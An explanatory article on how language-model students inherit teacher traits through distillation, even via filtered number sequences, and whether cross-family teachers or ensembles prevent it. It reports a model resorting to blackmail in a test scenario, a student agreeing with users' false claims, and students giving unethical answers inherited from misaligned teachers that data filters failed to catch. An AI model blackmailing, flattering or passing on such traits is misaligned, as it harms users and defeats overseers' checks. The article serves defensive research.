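# Cross-family teachers and teacher ensembles as a defense against inherited traits

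## What are inherited traits, and how might the choice of teacher stop them?

Distillation means training one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers of large language models use it to transfer a large model's abilities to a smaller, cheaper one, to combine several specialist models into one, and to produce training text faster than people could write it. The student often also picks up traits, which are dispositions of the teacher that the task does not call for, such as a favorite animal, a political slant, or a readiness to threaten people. A trait is inherited if the student acquires it through imitation.

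Such traits appear in commercial systems. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, an informal research update from 2026, describes three in Gemini 3 Flash after fine-tuning on example responses. The model doubts that the year is 2026, resorts to blackmail in a contrived test scenario, and expresses distress when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. The team traced the date confusion and the blackmail largely to the model that had written the example responses. Deleting the responses that displayed a behavior worked surprisingly poorly.

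Two proposed defenses change the teacher. One takes the training data from a cross-family teacher, which is a model with a separate origin. The other trains one student on data from several teachers, called a teacher ensemble, so that no single teacher's dispositions dominate.

### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model reads text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its developer first pretrains it on a very large body of text, which produces a base model, a network with a particular set of numerical weights. The developer can then turn the base model into a teacher by training it further or just by giving it a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. The student also starts from a base model, either the same one as the teacher or a different one.

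In hard-label distillation, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote. At each position, training raises the student's probability for the teacher's token. In soft-label distillation, the student trains on the teacher's whole set of probabilities for the next token. Suppose a teacher completing "The capital of Australia is" gives 95% to Canberra and 4% to Sydney. The hard label will usually be just "Canberra", while the soft label includes the 4% for Sydney.

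*The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (Wang, Kacuila and colleagues, 2026) points out that, with the usual measure of mismatch, training on sampled tokens aims on average at the same target as training on the teacher's full probabilities, although the results differ when data are limited. So if a trait shifts the teacher's probabilities by a percent or two, the shift is also present in the teacher's written text, but with more noise.

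The labels a developer can use often depend on their access to the teacher. A model behind a commercial interface may return only text, without probabilities, so the developer has to use hard labels. Soft labels also work best when both models split text into the same tokens. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) paired models from different families and computed the soft-label loss only over the tokens on which the two vocabularies agreed. Hard labels are therefore the easiest to use with a cross-family teacher.

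In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, and the teacher's probabilities are used to grade each token. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives the example of a student that takes a wrong step in a mathematical solution. The teacher's own solution doesn't contain that mistake, so it can't show the student how to continue from there, but a teacher that grades the student's attempt can respond to the mistake. Traits can also pass to the student this way. Tang and colleagues had students continue snippets of ordinary text, removed anything that mentioned the target animal, and had a biased teacher grade the rest. The students acquired the teacher's preference, although the teacher had written none of the text they trained on.

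### The number experiment

Most research on inherited traits builds on one experiment, which Alex Cloud and colleagues published as a 2025 preprint and in *Nature* in 2026. They called the effect subliminal learning, though non-semantic transfer is a plainer name, since the trait passes through data whose meaning is unrelated to the trait. The original work relied mainly on OpenAI models that outsiders can no longer fine-tune. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment on three models with downloadable weights (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-4B and Ministral 8B).

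Van der Weijden and colleagues made each teacher with a system prompt saying that it loved a given animal and thought about it all the time. They then asked it to continue sequences of numbers. A typical request, in the version printed in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), lists 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711 and asks for up to ten more values of at most three digits. A typical reply starts 654, 823, 571. Van der Weijden and colleagues collected 30,000 replies per teacher, discarded any that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers, and kept 10,000. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model on these replies, without the system prompt. They trained a control student the same way on numbers from a teacher that had no such prompt. Finally, they asked both students 50 differently worded questions, such as "In one word, what is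 your favorite animal?", 100 times each.

The Qwen students broadly reproduced the original result, and the effect was larger when politicians replaced the animals. The student trained on numbers from a teacher prompted to favor Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student.

Three of the ten animals (elephant, dog and tiger) came up less often after training on "their" numbers. Qwen students trained on animal numbers gave a clean one-animal answer only about half the time, down from 99%. Feng and colleagues found that many of their students replied "Qwen" when asked for a favorite animal, yet brought the animal up in answers to everyday questions. Questions that ask for a one-word answer can therefore miss much of what a student has inherited.

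Gemma showed a weaker effect than Qwen, and Ministral almost none. The reproduction used one training recipe for all three, and the effect depends heavily on the recipe, so these results don't establish that any model is immune. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen students in two ways on the same 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher. The student named the cat 3% of the time when they updated all of its weights, and 87% of the time when they used the most restrictive setting of LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. A failure to find transfer means little unless the same recipe produces transfer somewhere else, and claims that a defense has worked need the same check.

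Cloud's group tested for favorite animals because they are easy to count. The group also trained students on number sequences from misaligned teachers, models that gave malicious-seeming answers. According to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, these students gave more unethical and dangerous answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

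### Three routes, and what a filter can catch

A trait can reach the student through patterns specific to one base model, through faint cues of meaning or style, or through open expression.

The number experiment is the standard example of model-specific patterns. A prompt about owls shifts the network's internal state, which slightly changes the numbers it generates. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) argues that these side effects depend on the particular model. *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026) reports a similar effect without a teacher. Long and Paulo trained models on uniformly random numbers but left selected numbers out of the training signal, which changed the models' reported favorite animal. The most effective numbers to leave out varied between models, even between those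 made with the same recipe but different random seeds.

Faint cues carry ordinary meaning, and another model could in principle pick them up. Feng and colleagues examined a dataset of answers to everyday instructions from a teacher prompted to favor Catholicism. The dataset's makers had already removed every answer that an AI judge connected with Catholicism, but about one in two hundred of the remaining answers still contained a word such as "grace", "reverence" or "discernment". A different AI judge rejected about half of a sample of those answers, compared with 2% of the others. After this second judge filtered the data, students trained on it in the lowest-rank LoRA setting named Catholicism about half as often, though that comparison rests on a single training run.

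Open expression needs little explanation. The teacher despairs, flatters or lies in the training examples, and the student copies it.

A filter, whether a word list or an AI judge, checks examples one at a time and can catch a trait only where it is visible. It can catch open expression but only occasionally catches faint cues, and making it stricter soon brings diminishing returns. Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, trained a Qwen student on 20,000 answers from a Gemma model prone to expressions of distress. Removing the 1,011 answers in which a judge detected any negative emotion left the student with a mean distress score of 0.68 on a ten-point scale. Pooling the verdicts of several judging passes nearly doubled the number of discarded answers but lowered the score only to 0.63, a difference within the noise between training runs. Both scores were well above that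 of a student taught by a Llama model.

The signal from model-specific patterns may not exist in any single example. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in a biased teacher's sequences with a random draw that matched only how often the teacher used each number. Between 40% and 92% of the transfer survived in small Pythia models, a family of open research models, and 5% to 36% survived in OLMo, another open family. To the extent that the signal is a slight tilt in frequencies across thousands of replies, no single reply contains it, so deleting replies one by one cannot remove it.

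Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected, in Scientific American, that the researchers had failed to remove all references related to the trait. That looks wrong for the numbers, though the Catholicism data suggest it was largely right for ordinary prose. Cloud answered that even the model that had generated the numbers could not tell which trait they came from better than chance. In the open-weight reproduction, a simple classifier trained to separate panda-lover numbers from control numbers scored 0.53, where guessing would score 0.50.

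### What a different teacher should block

A cross-family teacher is one whose base model was pretrained separately from the student's. If model-specific patterns affect only models with the same base, then such a teacher's patterns should have no systematic effect on the student. This reasoning doesn't apply to faint cues or open expression, which any model competent in the language can pick up. Conmy chose a Qwen student for a Gemma teacher to "screen off" subliminal learning, at least "mostly", but the student still picked up the distress.

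An outside teacher may also help simply because it doesn't have the trait. This benefit applies to all three routes, but it doesn't depend on the teacher coming from a different model family. It disappears if the outside teacher has the same trait, or a different fault that nobody has looked for.

In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) assume that independently collected datasets for one task will share the intended skill but differ in their unwanted effects. Training an ensemble with one teacher per dataset, and keeping what the teachers have in common, should then preserve the skill and suppress the unwanted effects, however those effects would have reached the student. The assumption fails when most of the teachers share a trait. The method of combining teachers also matters, because averaging weakens a trait without removing it. If one of two teachers doubles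 a token's probability and the other leaves it unchanged, their average still raises it by half. The argument doesn't depend on which base models the teachers and student come from, and in the experiments they all started from the same one.

A simpler variant is to mix training data from several teachers. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) cites a finding by Simon Schrodi and colleagues that mixing data from differently biased teachers inhibits subliminal learning. However, the paper questions whether a developer would have several sufficiently capable teachers with unrelated biases.

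### Where the cross-family proposal came from

The proposal came from a finding by Cloud's group that transfer through numbers largely required teacher and student to share a base model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) later observed the same with other models in *Beyond Owls*, although some experiments have since found weak transfer between families. In an interview with VentureBeat, Cloud suggested that developers use models from "different families, or different base models within the same family". He said that a diverse committee of teachers "might be prohibitively expensive", but that two different base models, one for the teacher and one for the student, "might be sufficient to prevent the phenomenon". This was a reasonable inference from experiments on subliminal learning, but it did not extend to the other two routes.

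Some developers already work this way for other reasons. According to Google DeepMind, the fine-tuning responses for Olmo 3 came from two outside models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

Cloud's wording distinguishes a model family from a base model. A family is a set of models released under one name, and its members need not share a base model. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, began pretraining from different initial weights. The Pythia family includes models of identical size and architecture that differ in their starting weights and in the order of their training data. When Tang and colleagues used the same model as teacher and student, 97% of the students showed a stronger preference than any control student, with a median gain among them of 35 percentage points. When the teacher was a sibling that differed in both respects, 19% did, and the median gain was 0.8 points. VentureBeat's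 article was therefore wrong to give matching architecture as the condition for transfer.

Models with different names can also share a base. Anyone can fine-tune openly released weights and publish the result under a new name, so a developer who picked that model as an outside teacher could be using a fine-tuned copy of the student's base.

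## Why does non-semantic transfer favor a shared base model?

Alongside the number experiment, Cloud's group proved a theorem about students that start from the teacher's own base model. A small enough step of imitation moves such a student's weights toward the teacher's, or at worst perpendicular to that direction, whatever the prompts are about. This explains why transfer within one base model is so easy to produce. The theorem doesn't cover students with different starting weights, but it doesn't rule out transfer to them either, and researchers have since proposed mechanisms that imply different amounts of it.

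### One step of imitation

*Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) rederives the theorem for squared error, where the algebra is short. Let W be the base model's weights and W + D the teacher's, where D is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. Suppose we put all the model's output scores on a batch of prompts unrelated to the trait into one long list. A small change in the weights shifts this list roughly in proportion, so the teacher's outputs differ from the base model's by about JD, where J is the matrix of how much each output changes per unit change in each weight.

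The student starts at W. If its weights move by d, its squared error is

L(d) = ½ ‖Jd − JD‖²

Training moves the weights in whichever direction lowers the error fastest. At d = 0 that direction is JᵀJD, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped, so a step of size h gives d = h JᵀJD. The dot product of this step with D (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results) shows whether the student has moved toward the teacher:

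D · d = h (JD) · (JD) = h ‖JD‖²

A squared length is never negative, and this one is zero only if the trait does not change the outputs for these prompts. The student never has access to D and is trained only on JD, the trait's side effects on unrelated outputs. But J, the matrix that maps the teacher's weight change to those side effects, also determines how the student's weights respond to them, so the step moves the student toward D.

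Now suppose the student has another base model, with its own matrix J′. D is useless as a yardstick here, because its entries refer to the weights of a different network. Let u instead be the weight change that would give this student the trait. The student's outputs differ from the teacher's by G + JD, where G is the general difference between the two base models. A control student, whose teacher lacks the trait, has only G to make up. Their first steps are h J′ᵀ(G + JD) and h J′ᵀG. Subtracting one from the other leaves h J′ᵀJD, and the dot product of that with u is

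h (J′u) · (JD)

JD is the change that the trait makes to the teacher's outputs, and J′u is the change that it would make to the student's. Training on the teacher's outputs pushes the student toward the trait to the extent that these two changes align. With a shared base, J′ = J and u = D, so the changes are identical. With different bases, their inner product can be positive, negative or zero.

The following table uses invented values to illustrate the calculation. Suppose there are only two outputs, the scores for the numbers 654 and 823, and the trait raises the teacher's score for 654 by 2 and lowers its score for 823 by 1, so JD = (2, −1).

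| Student | Mark the trait would leave, J′u | Pull toward the trait, (J′u) · (JD) |
|---|---|---|
| Same base | (2, −1) | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Other base, unrelated side effects | (1, 2) | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Other base, some shared meaning | (1.5, 0.5) | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 |

A student with (−1, 1) would get −3, and training would push it away from the trait. As for shared meaning, two models that have both read that cats have nine lives might both favor the number 9 when prompted to love cats. Blank and colleagues used an AI judge to look for such associations in their number data, including 18 for the hours a day that cats sleep and character codes that spell "cat".

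Real models produce many thousands of output scores, and over lists that long the products of unrelated entries mostly cancel. The cosine similarity between two random lists of length n (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions) is typically about 1/√n, or 0.01 for 10,000 entries. So if two families had unrelated side effects, the pull would usually be weak. But a trait's side effects are not random, and any regularity that both models learned from similar training text could increase the overlap.

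### How far the one-step argument reaches

The theorem covers only one training step, while actual training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested the effect over many steps using a toy experiment devised by Cloud's group. A small network has ten outputs for recognizing handwritten digits and a few extra outputs with no assigned purpose. The teacher is trained to recognize digits. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and is trained only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. It learns to recognize digits without ever training on them. In Kitkana and Arora's version, students with three extra outputs averaged 55% accuracy over 100 runs, compared with 10% for guessing.

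About 78% of the training steps pointed in a direction that also improved digit recognition, but the alignment was slight, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed that small component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the students matched the extra outputs as well as before. Very slight alignment can therefore transmit a great deal if it persists. This is a reason not to assume that weak alignment between models from different families is harmless, since its effects could also add up over a long training run.

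Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, used the same toy network to predict how much would transfer. Before training any student, Madl computed the cosine similarity between the student's first step and the teacher's weight change D. Across 54 kinds of random noise, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the students' eventual accuracy. The unnormalized squared length from the theorem had no predictive value. For one fine-grained noise, the calculation gave a predicted accuracy of 0.815 and the students reached 0.825, although Madl had expected little transfer because digits are smooth shapes.

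When teacher and student started from different random weights, the product was zero or negative for every teacher Madl examined, and the students stayed at chance. Madl then produced a similar dependence on a shared base in a pretrained language model by sending the signal through an extra, randomly initialized output layer. With each of 16 such layers, a student that shared the teacher's base became more biased toward one word than a student with a different base. Both biases were small, with the word's probability at 0.048 for the shared base and 0.016 for the different one, so this experiment supports the direction of the effect more than its size.

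Among other simplifications, the derivation assumes that outputs change in proportion to weights, which becomes less accurate as the teacher trains longer. In Madl's network, the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual first steps fell from 0.98 to 0.87 as D grew. The approximation is probably least accurate for a cross-family student. A same-base student begins close to its target, but a cross-family student must also make up the general difference G, and J′ changes as it does so. The formula's prediction for its first step may have little bearing on where it ends up.

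The formula also gives the same pull when two models swap roles, provided that each model's u is the change that would make it a teacher. But Tang and colleagues found that swapping roles could greatly change the amount of transfer, even between models of identical size and architecture, so something beyond the first-step product must matter. They also found that the ability to transmit a preference and the ability to acquire one develop at different times during pretraining, so a model can be an effective teacher but a poor student.

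The derivation assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but the teacher in the number experiment was only given a system prompt. The argument still applies if some small change to the network would have about the same effect as the prompt, and Blank and colleagues found a candidate for that change.

### Steering vectors

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which its layers update in turn. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations can push the model toward a topic, mood or manner of speaking. Blank and colleagues argue that a prompt such as "You love cats" works roughly like a steering vector, and that the student learns to supply the vector without the prompt.

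To extract the teacher's vector, they ran the original model on number prompts twice, once with the cat prompt and once with a neutral one, and averaged the difference in activations at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The student's vector is the average difference between the fine-tuned student and the original model, both with the neutral prompt. Over the first 1,000 steps of training, the student's activations shifted increasingly in the direction of the teacher's vector. In students trained on a neutral teacher's numbers, the cosine similarity with that vector stayed near 0.1.

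Blank and colleagues tested whether the two similar vectors cause transfer or are just a by-product of it. First they kept the cat prompt but removed the vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers. Students trained on these numbers acquired almost none of the preference. When the researchers dropped the prompt and added the vector instead, students acquired the preference. They then ran similar tests on the student's vector. Adding it to the original model made that model name the animal much more often, without any training. Resetting the trained student's activations along this one direction to their original values removed more than half of the effect.

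The vector was therefore largely necessary and largely sufficient. This held for code and paraphrased prose as well as numbers, and also when the teacher had acquired its preference by fine-tuning. In Qwen, however, adding the student's vector did not fully reproduce the trained preference, and removing it left some of the preference behind.

When the researchers steered a teacher with a random vector, the student learned the vector but acquired no recognizable trait. The account also explains this result, because the student copies a direction whose effect depends on the network. In one model, a certain direction corresponds to cats and also makes certain numbers slightly more likely. Another model represents cats differently, with different side effects on numbers, so the first model's numbers don't consistently push it toward cats.

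Blank and colleagues tested this explanation by cross-scoring. They extracted vectors for ten traits (four animals and six emotions) in both Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B. They measured how well each model predicted replies from trait-prompted teachers, with and without its own vector for that trait applied. If OLMo's cat vector makes Qwen's cat-prompted numbers easier for OLMo to predict, training OLMo on those numbers should push it toward the vector, because training rewards better prediction. The test therefore gives a rough measure of the sign of (J′u) · (JD) in real models.

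Each model's vectors reliably improved its predictions of its own replies. OLMo's vectors made Qwen's numbers harder to predict, as if the product were negative. With two related models, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Think, the vectors helped in every combination.

This fits the idea that the side effects are specific to a model, but the test has weaknesses. OLMo's vectors also failed to help with Qwen's unfiltered replies, which expressed the traits openly. Students can learn an openly expressed trait from another family, as Qwen learned distress from Gemma, so cross-scoring evidently misses some signals that training would pick up. The score also compares steered with unsteered predictions of the same text, so a vector that disturbed OLMo's handling of all numbers would make Qwen's numbers harder to predict whether or not they carried a trait. The derivation needs a comparison with numbers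 from a neutral teacher to rule that out.

The account predicts both which traits transfer and which models they transfer between. Blank and colleagues tried to induce preferences for 16 animals in Qwen by steering, and the preferences they could induce tended to be the ones that students acquired from numbers. Four that they couldn't induce at all (for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) did not transfer. Tang and colleagues found the same correlation in small Pythia models, but it disappeared once they controlled for the strength of each teacher's preference. Steerability may be mostly an indirect measure of that strength.

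*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) supports one half of the account and contradicts the other. Adding random noise to the weights of teacher and student increased transfer by a factor of 2.7 in Gemma and 1.8 in Llama. This result comes from a single version of the experiment, but it suggests that the signal travels through accidental structure in the weights, which should differ between model families. The paper also compared the students' activations and found that students of steered teachers had imitated the steering vector, but students of prompted teachers had not. Blank and colleagues found vector imitation with prompted teachers too, and the disagreement is unresolved.

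### Entangled tokens and shared vocabulary

Zur, Loftus and colleagues proposed an earlier explanation, token entanglement, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*. *Was it owl a dream* explains that a model's list of activations is much shorter than its vocabulary, so some unrelated tokens become coupled, and raising the probability of one raises the probability of the other. A teacher prompted to love owls would then produce certain numbers slightly more often, and a student trained to produce those numbers would become more likely to say "owl". If the couplings are accidents of pretraining, they should differ between model families, so little should transfer from one family to another.

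There is good evidence that entanglement isn't the main cause. Blank and colleagues report that Simon Schrodi's group excluded the entangled tokens from training and still found transfer. They also report that the student never names the cat as its least favorite animal. A student that had merely become more likely to produce the word "cat" should sometimes do so.

The term "entanglement" is also ambiguous. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) points out that a link between an animal and a number could mean that their probabilities rise together, that their output vectors point in similar directions, that the animal is readable from the model's internal state, or that this state controls the answer. Evidence for one of these doesn't establish the others. Comparisons of entanglement between families are also hard to interpret unless they account for tokenization, because a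 number that is one token in one model may be several in another. In Qwen, an apparent reversal of the association vanished when the analysis compared only numbers of the same token length.

Madl's experiments show that some couplings do carry over and are not accidents. Madl fine-tuned Pythia-410M to favor a single word, such as "seven", and trained a student to match the teacher's probabilities on random text. The training loss excluded the favored word, but the student's probability of producing it on neutral prompts still rose from below 0.0001 to about 0.5. The teacher had also made "eight", "nine" and "six" more likely. Their output vectors are close to that of "seven", so when the student learned to make these words more likely, it made "seven" more likely too. When Madl edited the student's output layer to remove the overlap between the favored word and its neighbors, the favored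 word's probability fell below 0.001. An edit of the same size in random directions had no effect.

Sharing the teacher's base gave no advantage here. Students built on RedPajama-3B, which was pretrained separately with the same tokenizer, reached an average probability of 0.58, compared with 0.53 for a student that shared the teacher's base. Models trained on similar text learn similar neighborhoods of words. Madl compared each favored word's 40 nearest neighbors in Pythia-410M and a separately trained sibling model, and found that about two-thirds of the combined list appeared in both models' lists.

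This result limits the cross-family defense, but it is less surprising than transfer from numbers to owls. "Seven" and "eight" are close in any model trained on English, so the case resembles the third row of the table, where the two models share some meaning. Deleting every "seven" from the data would not prevent the transfer. When Madl passed on a preference for a digit through the teacher's number sequences, the same mechanism operated but the effect was much smaller. The student's probability for the digit rose from 0.00015 to 0.017.

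Madl also found that one direction in the activations accounted for about 99% of the variation in how much each token rose. Steering vectors and entangled tokens may therefore reflect the same process, in which the student learns an internal direction and the output layer determines which tokens that direction promotes.

Broader behaviors seem to depend less on the vocabulary. Madl trained a Gemma teacher to agree with users' factual claims even when they were false, then trained a student on its probabilities while leaving words such as "yes", "no", "right" and "wrong" out of the loss. The student acquired 63% of the teacher's tendency. Leaving out the neighbors of those words as well reduced this only to 59%, whereas the equivalent step had nearly eliminated the bias toward "seven". If flattery is transferred through the internal layers, which vary more between base models than word neighborhoods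 do, then changing the base should obstruct it more than it obstructs transfer through word neighborhoods. The experiment doesn't test this, because the student shared its teacher's base. The prompts also contained factual claims to agree or disagree with, so the experiment is a weaker analogy to learning from unrelated numbers.

### Where the signal is, and how the student reads it

Schrodi's group proposed that most of the signal comes from divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different biases would choose different next tokens. Brockers and colleagues put these at around five percent of all tokens. This fits hard-label distillation well, because where the trait shifts the teacher's probabilities without changing its choice, the text matches a neutral teacher's. Only the positions where the choice changes can teach the student about the trait.

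Blank and colleagues object that this locates the signal without explaining how a student turns it into a love of owls. It also doesn't give a clear prediction across families. A Llama student given Qwen's numbers would train on the same text as a Qwen student, including every place where the trait changed the teacher's choice. Transfer depends on whether an owl-loving Llama would have made the same choices in those places, which we can't tell just from knowing where they are.

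*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to training with LoRA. In its Qwen students, the weights LoRA added mattered mainly in the first half of the network, at the tokens that spell the model's own name. Enabling them only there reproduced the preference, while enabling them everywhere else did not. If LoRA were necessary, a developer could avoid the problem by updating all the weights instead of changing the teacher. But no single training method appears to be essential. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* reports transfer at every LoRA setting and with full fine-tuning, given a suitable learning rate and enough data. Tang and colleagues also obtained it in Pythia with full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent, although plain gradient descent had failed in Blank and colleagues' setup.

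Brockers and colleagues present the most direct challenge to the shared-base explanation. They worked out which parts of the starting network teacher and student need to share by giving the student in the digit network new random weights in one part at a time. The student learned less efficiently with new hidden layers, but it still learned to recognize digits if there were enough extra outputs. It stayed at chance with new digit outputs, however many extra outputs there were. Students with one hidden layer more or fewer than the teacher also succeeded, as did a convolutional network.

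The proposed explanation is that each extra output is a fixed random summary of the teacher's internal representation. A student that matches enough of these summaries on enough noise images has to build a similar representation, even if its weights look nothing like the teacher's. Its digit outputs were never trained, but they can use this representation because they match the teacher's. The theorem doesn't guarantee transfer to a student with new hidden layers, but such a student still acquires the trait after many steps, so the lack of a guarantee offers only limited protection.

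The output layers have to be compatible. Brockers and colleagues calculated that if random noise disturbs the weights of the student's extra outputs, the student's alignment with the teacher's updates shrinks on average to at most 1/√(1 + r²) of its former value, where r is the size of the noise relative to the weights. Noise half as large as the weights leaves at most 89% of the alignment on average, and a large enough disturbance can make the alignment negative. A shared initialization is not sufficient, since transfer collapsed in very wide networks, where the outputs drifted apart during training.

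Brockers and colleagues expect the idea to extend to language models, with number tokens in the role of the extra outputs and trait words in the role of the digit outputs. Differences between two models' hidden layers would then matter little, as long as their output layers corresponded. This prediction is less reassuring than that of the steering-vector account, especially for models that share a tokenizer. Brockers and colleagues leave open whether the idea applies to families with different tokenizers. Feng and colleagues have since found a little transfer in one such pair. A Llama student trained on numbers from a cat-loving Qwen teacher named the cat in a few percent of its answers, compared with 57% to 80% for a Qwen student.

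## How much non-semantic transfer survives a change of family?

When the student trains on number sequences, using a teacher from another family removes most of the transfer, but some experiments have still detected a small amount. Changing the family matters much less when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, although that kind of transfer may depend largely on meaning.

### Experiments that found no transfer

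Blank and colleagues ran the number experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B, each serving as teacher to the other. In their standard recipe, a student makes two passes over 10,000 number sequences. They then asked each student the usual questions about favorite animals and collected 5,000 answers per student.

| Teacher | Student | Animal | Named before training | Named after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
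| OLMo | Qwen | cat | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| OLMo | Qwen | dog | 10.1% | 5.2% |
| OLMo | Qwen | tiger | 8.4% | 2.6% |
| Qwen | OLMo | cat | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Qwen | OLMo | dog | 11.9% | 13.2% |
| Qwen | OLMo | tiger | 11.3% | 6.2% |

Only two of the six rates rose, and the larger rise was 1.3 percentage points. By comparison, Qwen students of a cat-loving Qwen teacher named the cat in an average of 67.7% of their answers over six training runs.

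The baseline here is the untrained model, not a control student. Training on numbers can change how a model answers questions about animals, as it did in the open-weight reproduction. A control student might have named dogs or tigers even less often than these students did, in which case the comparison understates the trait's effect. Any hidden effect for cats would be small, because even if a control student had never named the cat, the trait could have added at most 1.2 points in Qwen and 1.7 in OLMo.

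Blank and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 models of four other sizes on the 7B teacher's cat numbers. After training, the students' rates had changed by −3.7 to +0.7 points. Models of different sizes can't share starting weights, so this result supports Cloud's suggestion that using a different base model within the same family may be enough to prevent transfer, at least for data like these.

*Beyond Owls* tested the transfer of a skill rather than a preference, using ordinary prose rather than numbers. The teacher, a Qwen3.6-35B model trained to count how often a letter occurs in a string of words, answered 11,000 everyday instructions. Anything containing words related to spelling or letter counting was then filtered out. After training on the remaining answers, a student with the same base rose from 27.3% to 44.1% on the counting test, while its control scored 26.6%. A student built on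 Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control and 9.8% before any training. Training Nemotron directly on counting questions raised its score to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the task.

This experiment has a proper control, but the two students differed greatly in counting ability before training. The test spread its correct answers evenly over the numbers from 0 to 10, so a model that always gave the same number would score 9.1%. Nemotron started close to that level, whereas Qwen already had some counting ability that the teacher's answers could strengthen. The same researchers also tried to transmit a skill the student lacked entirely, predicting the outputs of a small random neural network. A student trained on the teacher's text learned the answer format but predicted no better than a constant guess, even though it shared the teacher's base model. Nemotron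 might therefore have failed to learn counting from this kind of data with any teacher.

*Beyond Owls* also cites a finding from Cloud's group that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

### Weak transfer from a million sequences

Feng and colleagues found weak transfer from Qwen to Llama using far more data. They had a Qwen2.5-7B teacher with a preference for cats generate one million number sequences, then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen students on all of them with the same settings. Llama named the cat in none of 1,000 answers before training and in a few percent afterwards, which is a clear increase but far below the Qwen students' 57% to 80%.

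Each setting had one training run, but two more runs per student, on 200,000 of the sequences, showed the same gap. There was no control student trained on neutral Qwen numbers, so it is unclear how much of Llama's increase came from number training in general. Number training probably doesn't explain the whole increase, since most of the rates in the table above fell.

Feng and colleagues note that Schrodi's group had already reported some transfer through numbers between Gemma and Qwen models. Tang and colleagues describe those results as a few modest cases.

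### Searching thousands of students for transfer

Tang and colleagues ran a much larger study of number transfer between models. They used Pythia-160M for most of their detailed experiments, which has only 160 million weights, so they could do tens of thousands of training runs.

Base models of this size continue text and don't follow instructions, so the researchers adapted the number experiment. To make a teacher, they fine-tuned a model to finish 50 phrases such as "My favorite animal is the" with the chosen animal. The teacher then continued lists of numbers, and each student trained on 10,000 of these continuations. The researchers measured each student's preference as the probability it assigned to the animal after 50 new phrases. Each control student trained the same way on numbers from the teacher's base model, which had no added preference.

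For most pairs of models, the researchers made ten versions of the teacher and tried 30 to 56 training recipes for the student. Many of these combinations produced no transfer between different models, and an average over all of them could have hidden transfer that occurred in only a few. They therefore counted "exceedances", students that gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did for the same pair of models.

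Some students will beat every control by luck. If a pair has 30 recipes with one control each, and the trait makes no difference, a student should beat all 30 controls about once in 31 tries (3%). To test whether luck could explain the observed count, the researchers randomly chose a new control for each recipe from the runs that shared the same models and recipe, then counted again. They repeated this 20,000 times. Between Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B, 774 of the 5,520 students beat every control. In 95% of the random reassignments, 229 or fewer did.

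| Teacher and student | Share of students above every control | Median gain among those students (points) | Largest gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-160M (dog, cat, lion, pig)** | | | |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
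| **OLMo-1B (elephant)** | | | |
| Same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| Same starting weights, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| Different starting weights, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| Both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| **Across sizes and families (dog)** | | | |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Every row has far more exceedances than chance would produce, so transfer through numbers doesn't strictly require the teacher and student to share starting weights, data order, training corpus, size or architecture.

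The medians cover only the students that beat every control, so the 2.5 points for Pythia and OLMo is the typical gain among just 14% of students. The Pythia rows combine four animals, while the last two rows cover only dogs, which transferred best. The 2.5 points between families should therefore be compared with the Pythia medians for dogs alone, which were 49.0 points when teacher and student were the same model and 5.6 when they were siblings that differed in both starting weights and data order.

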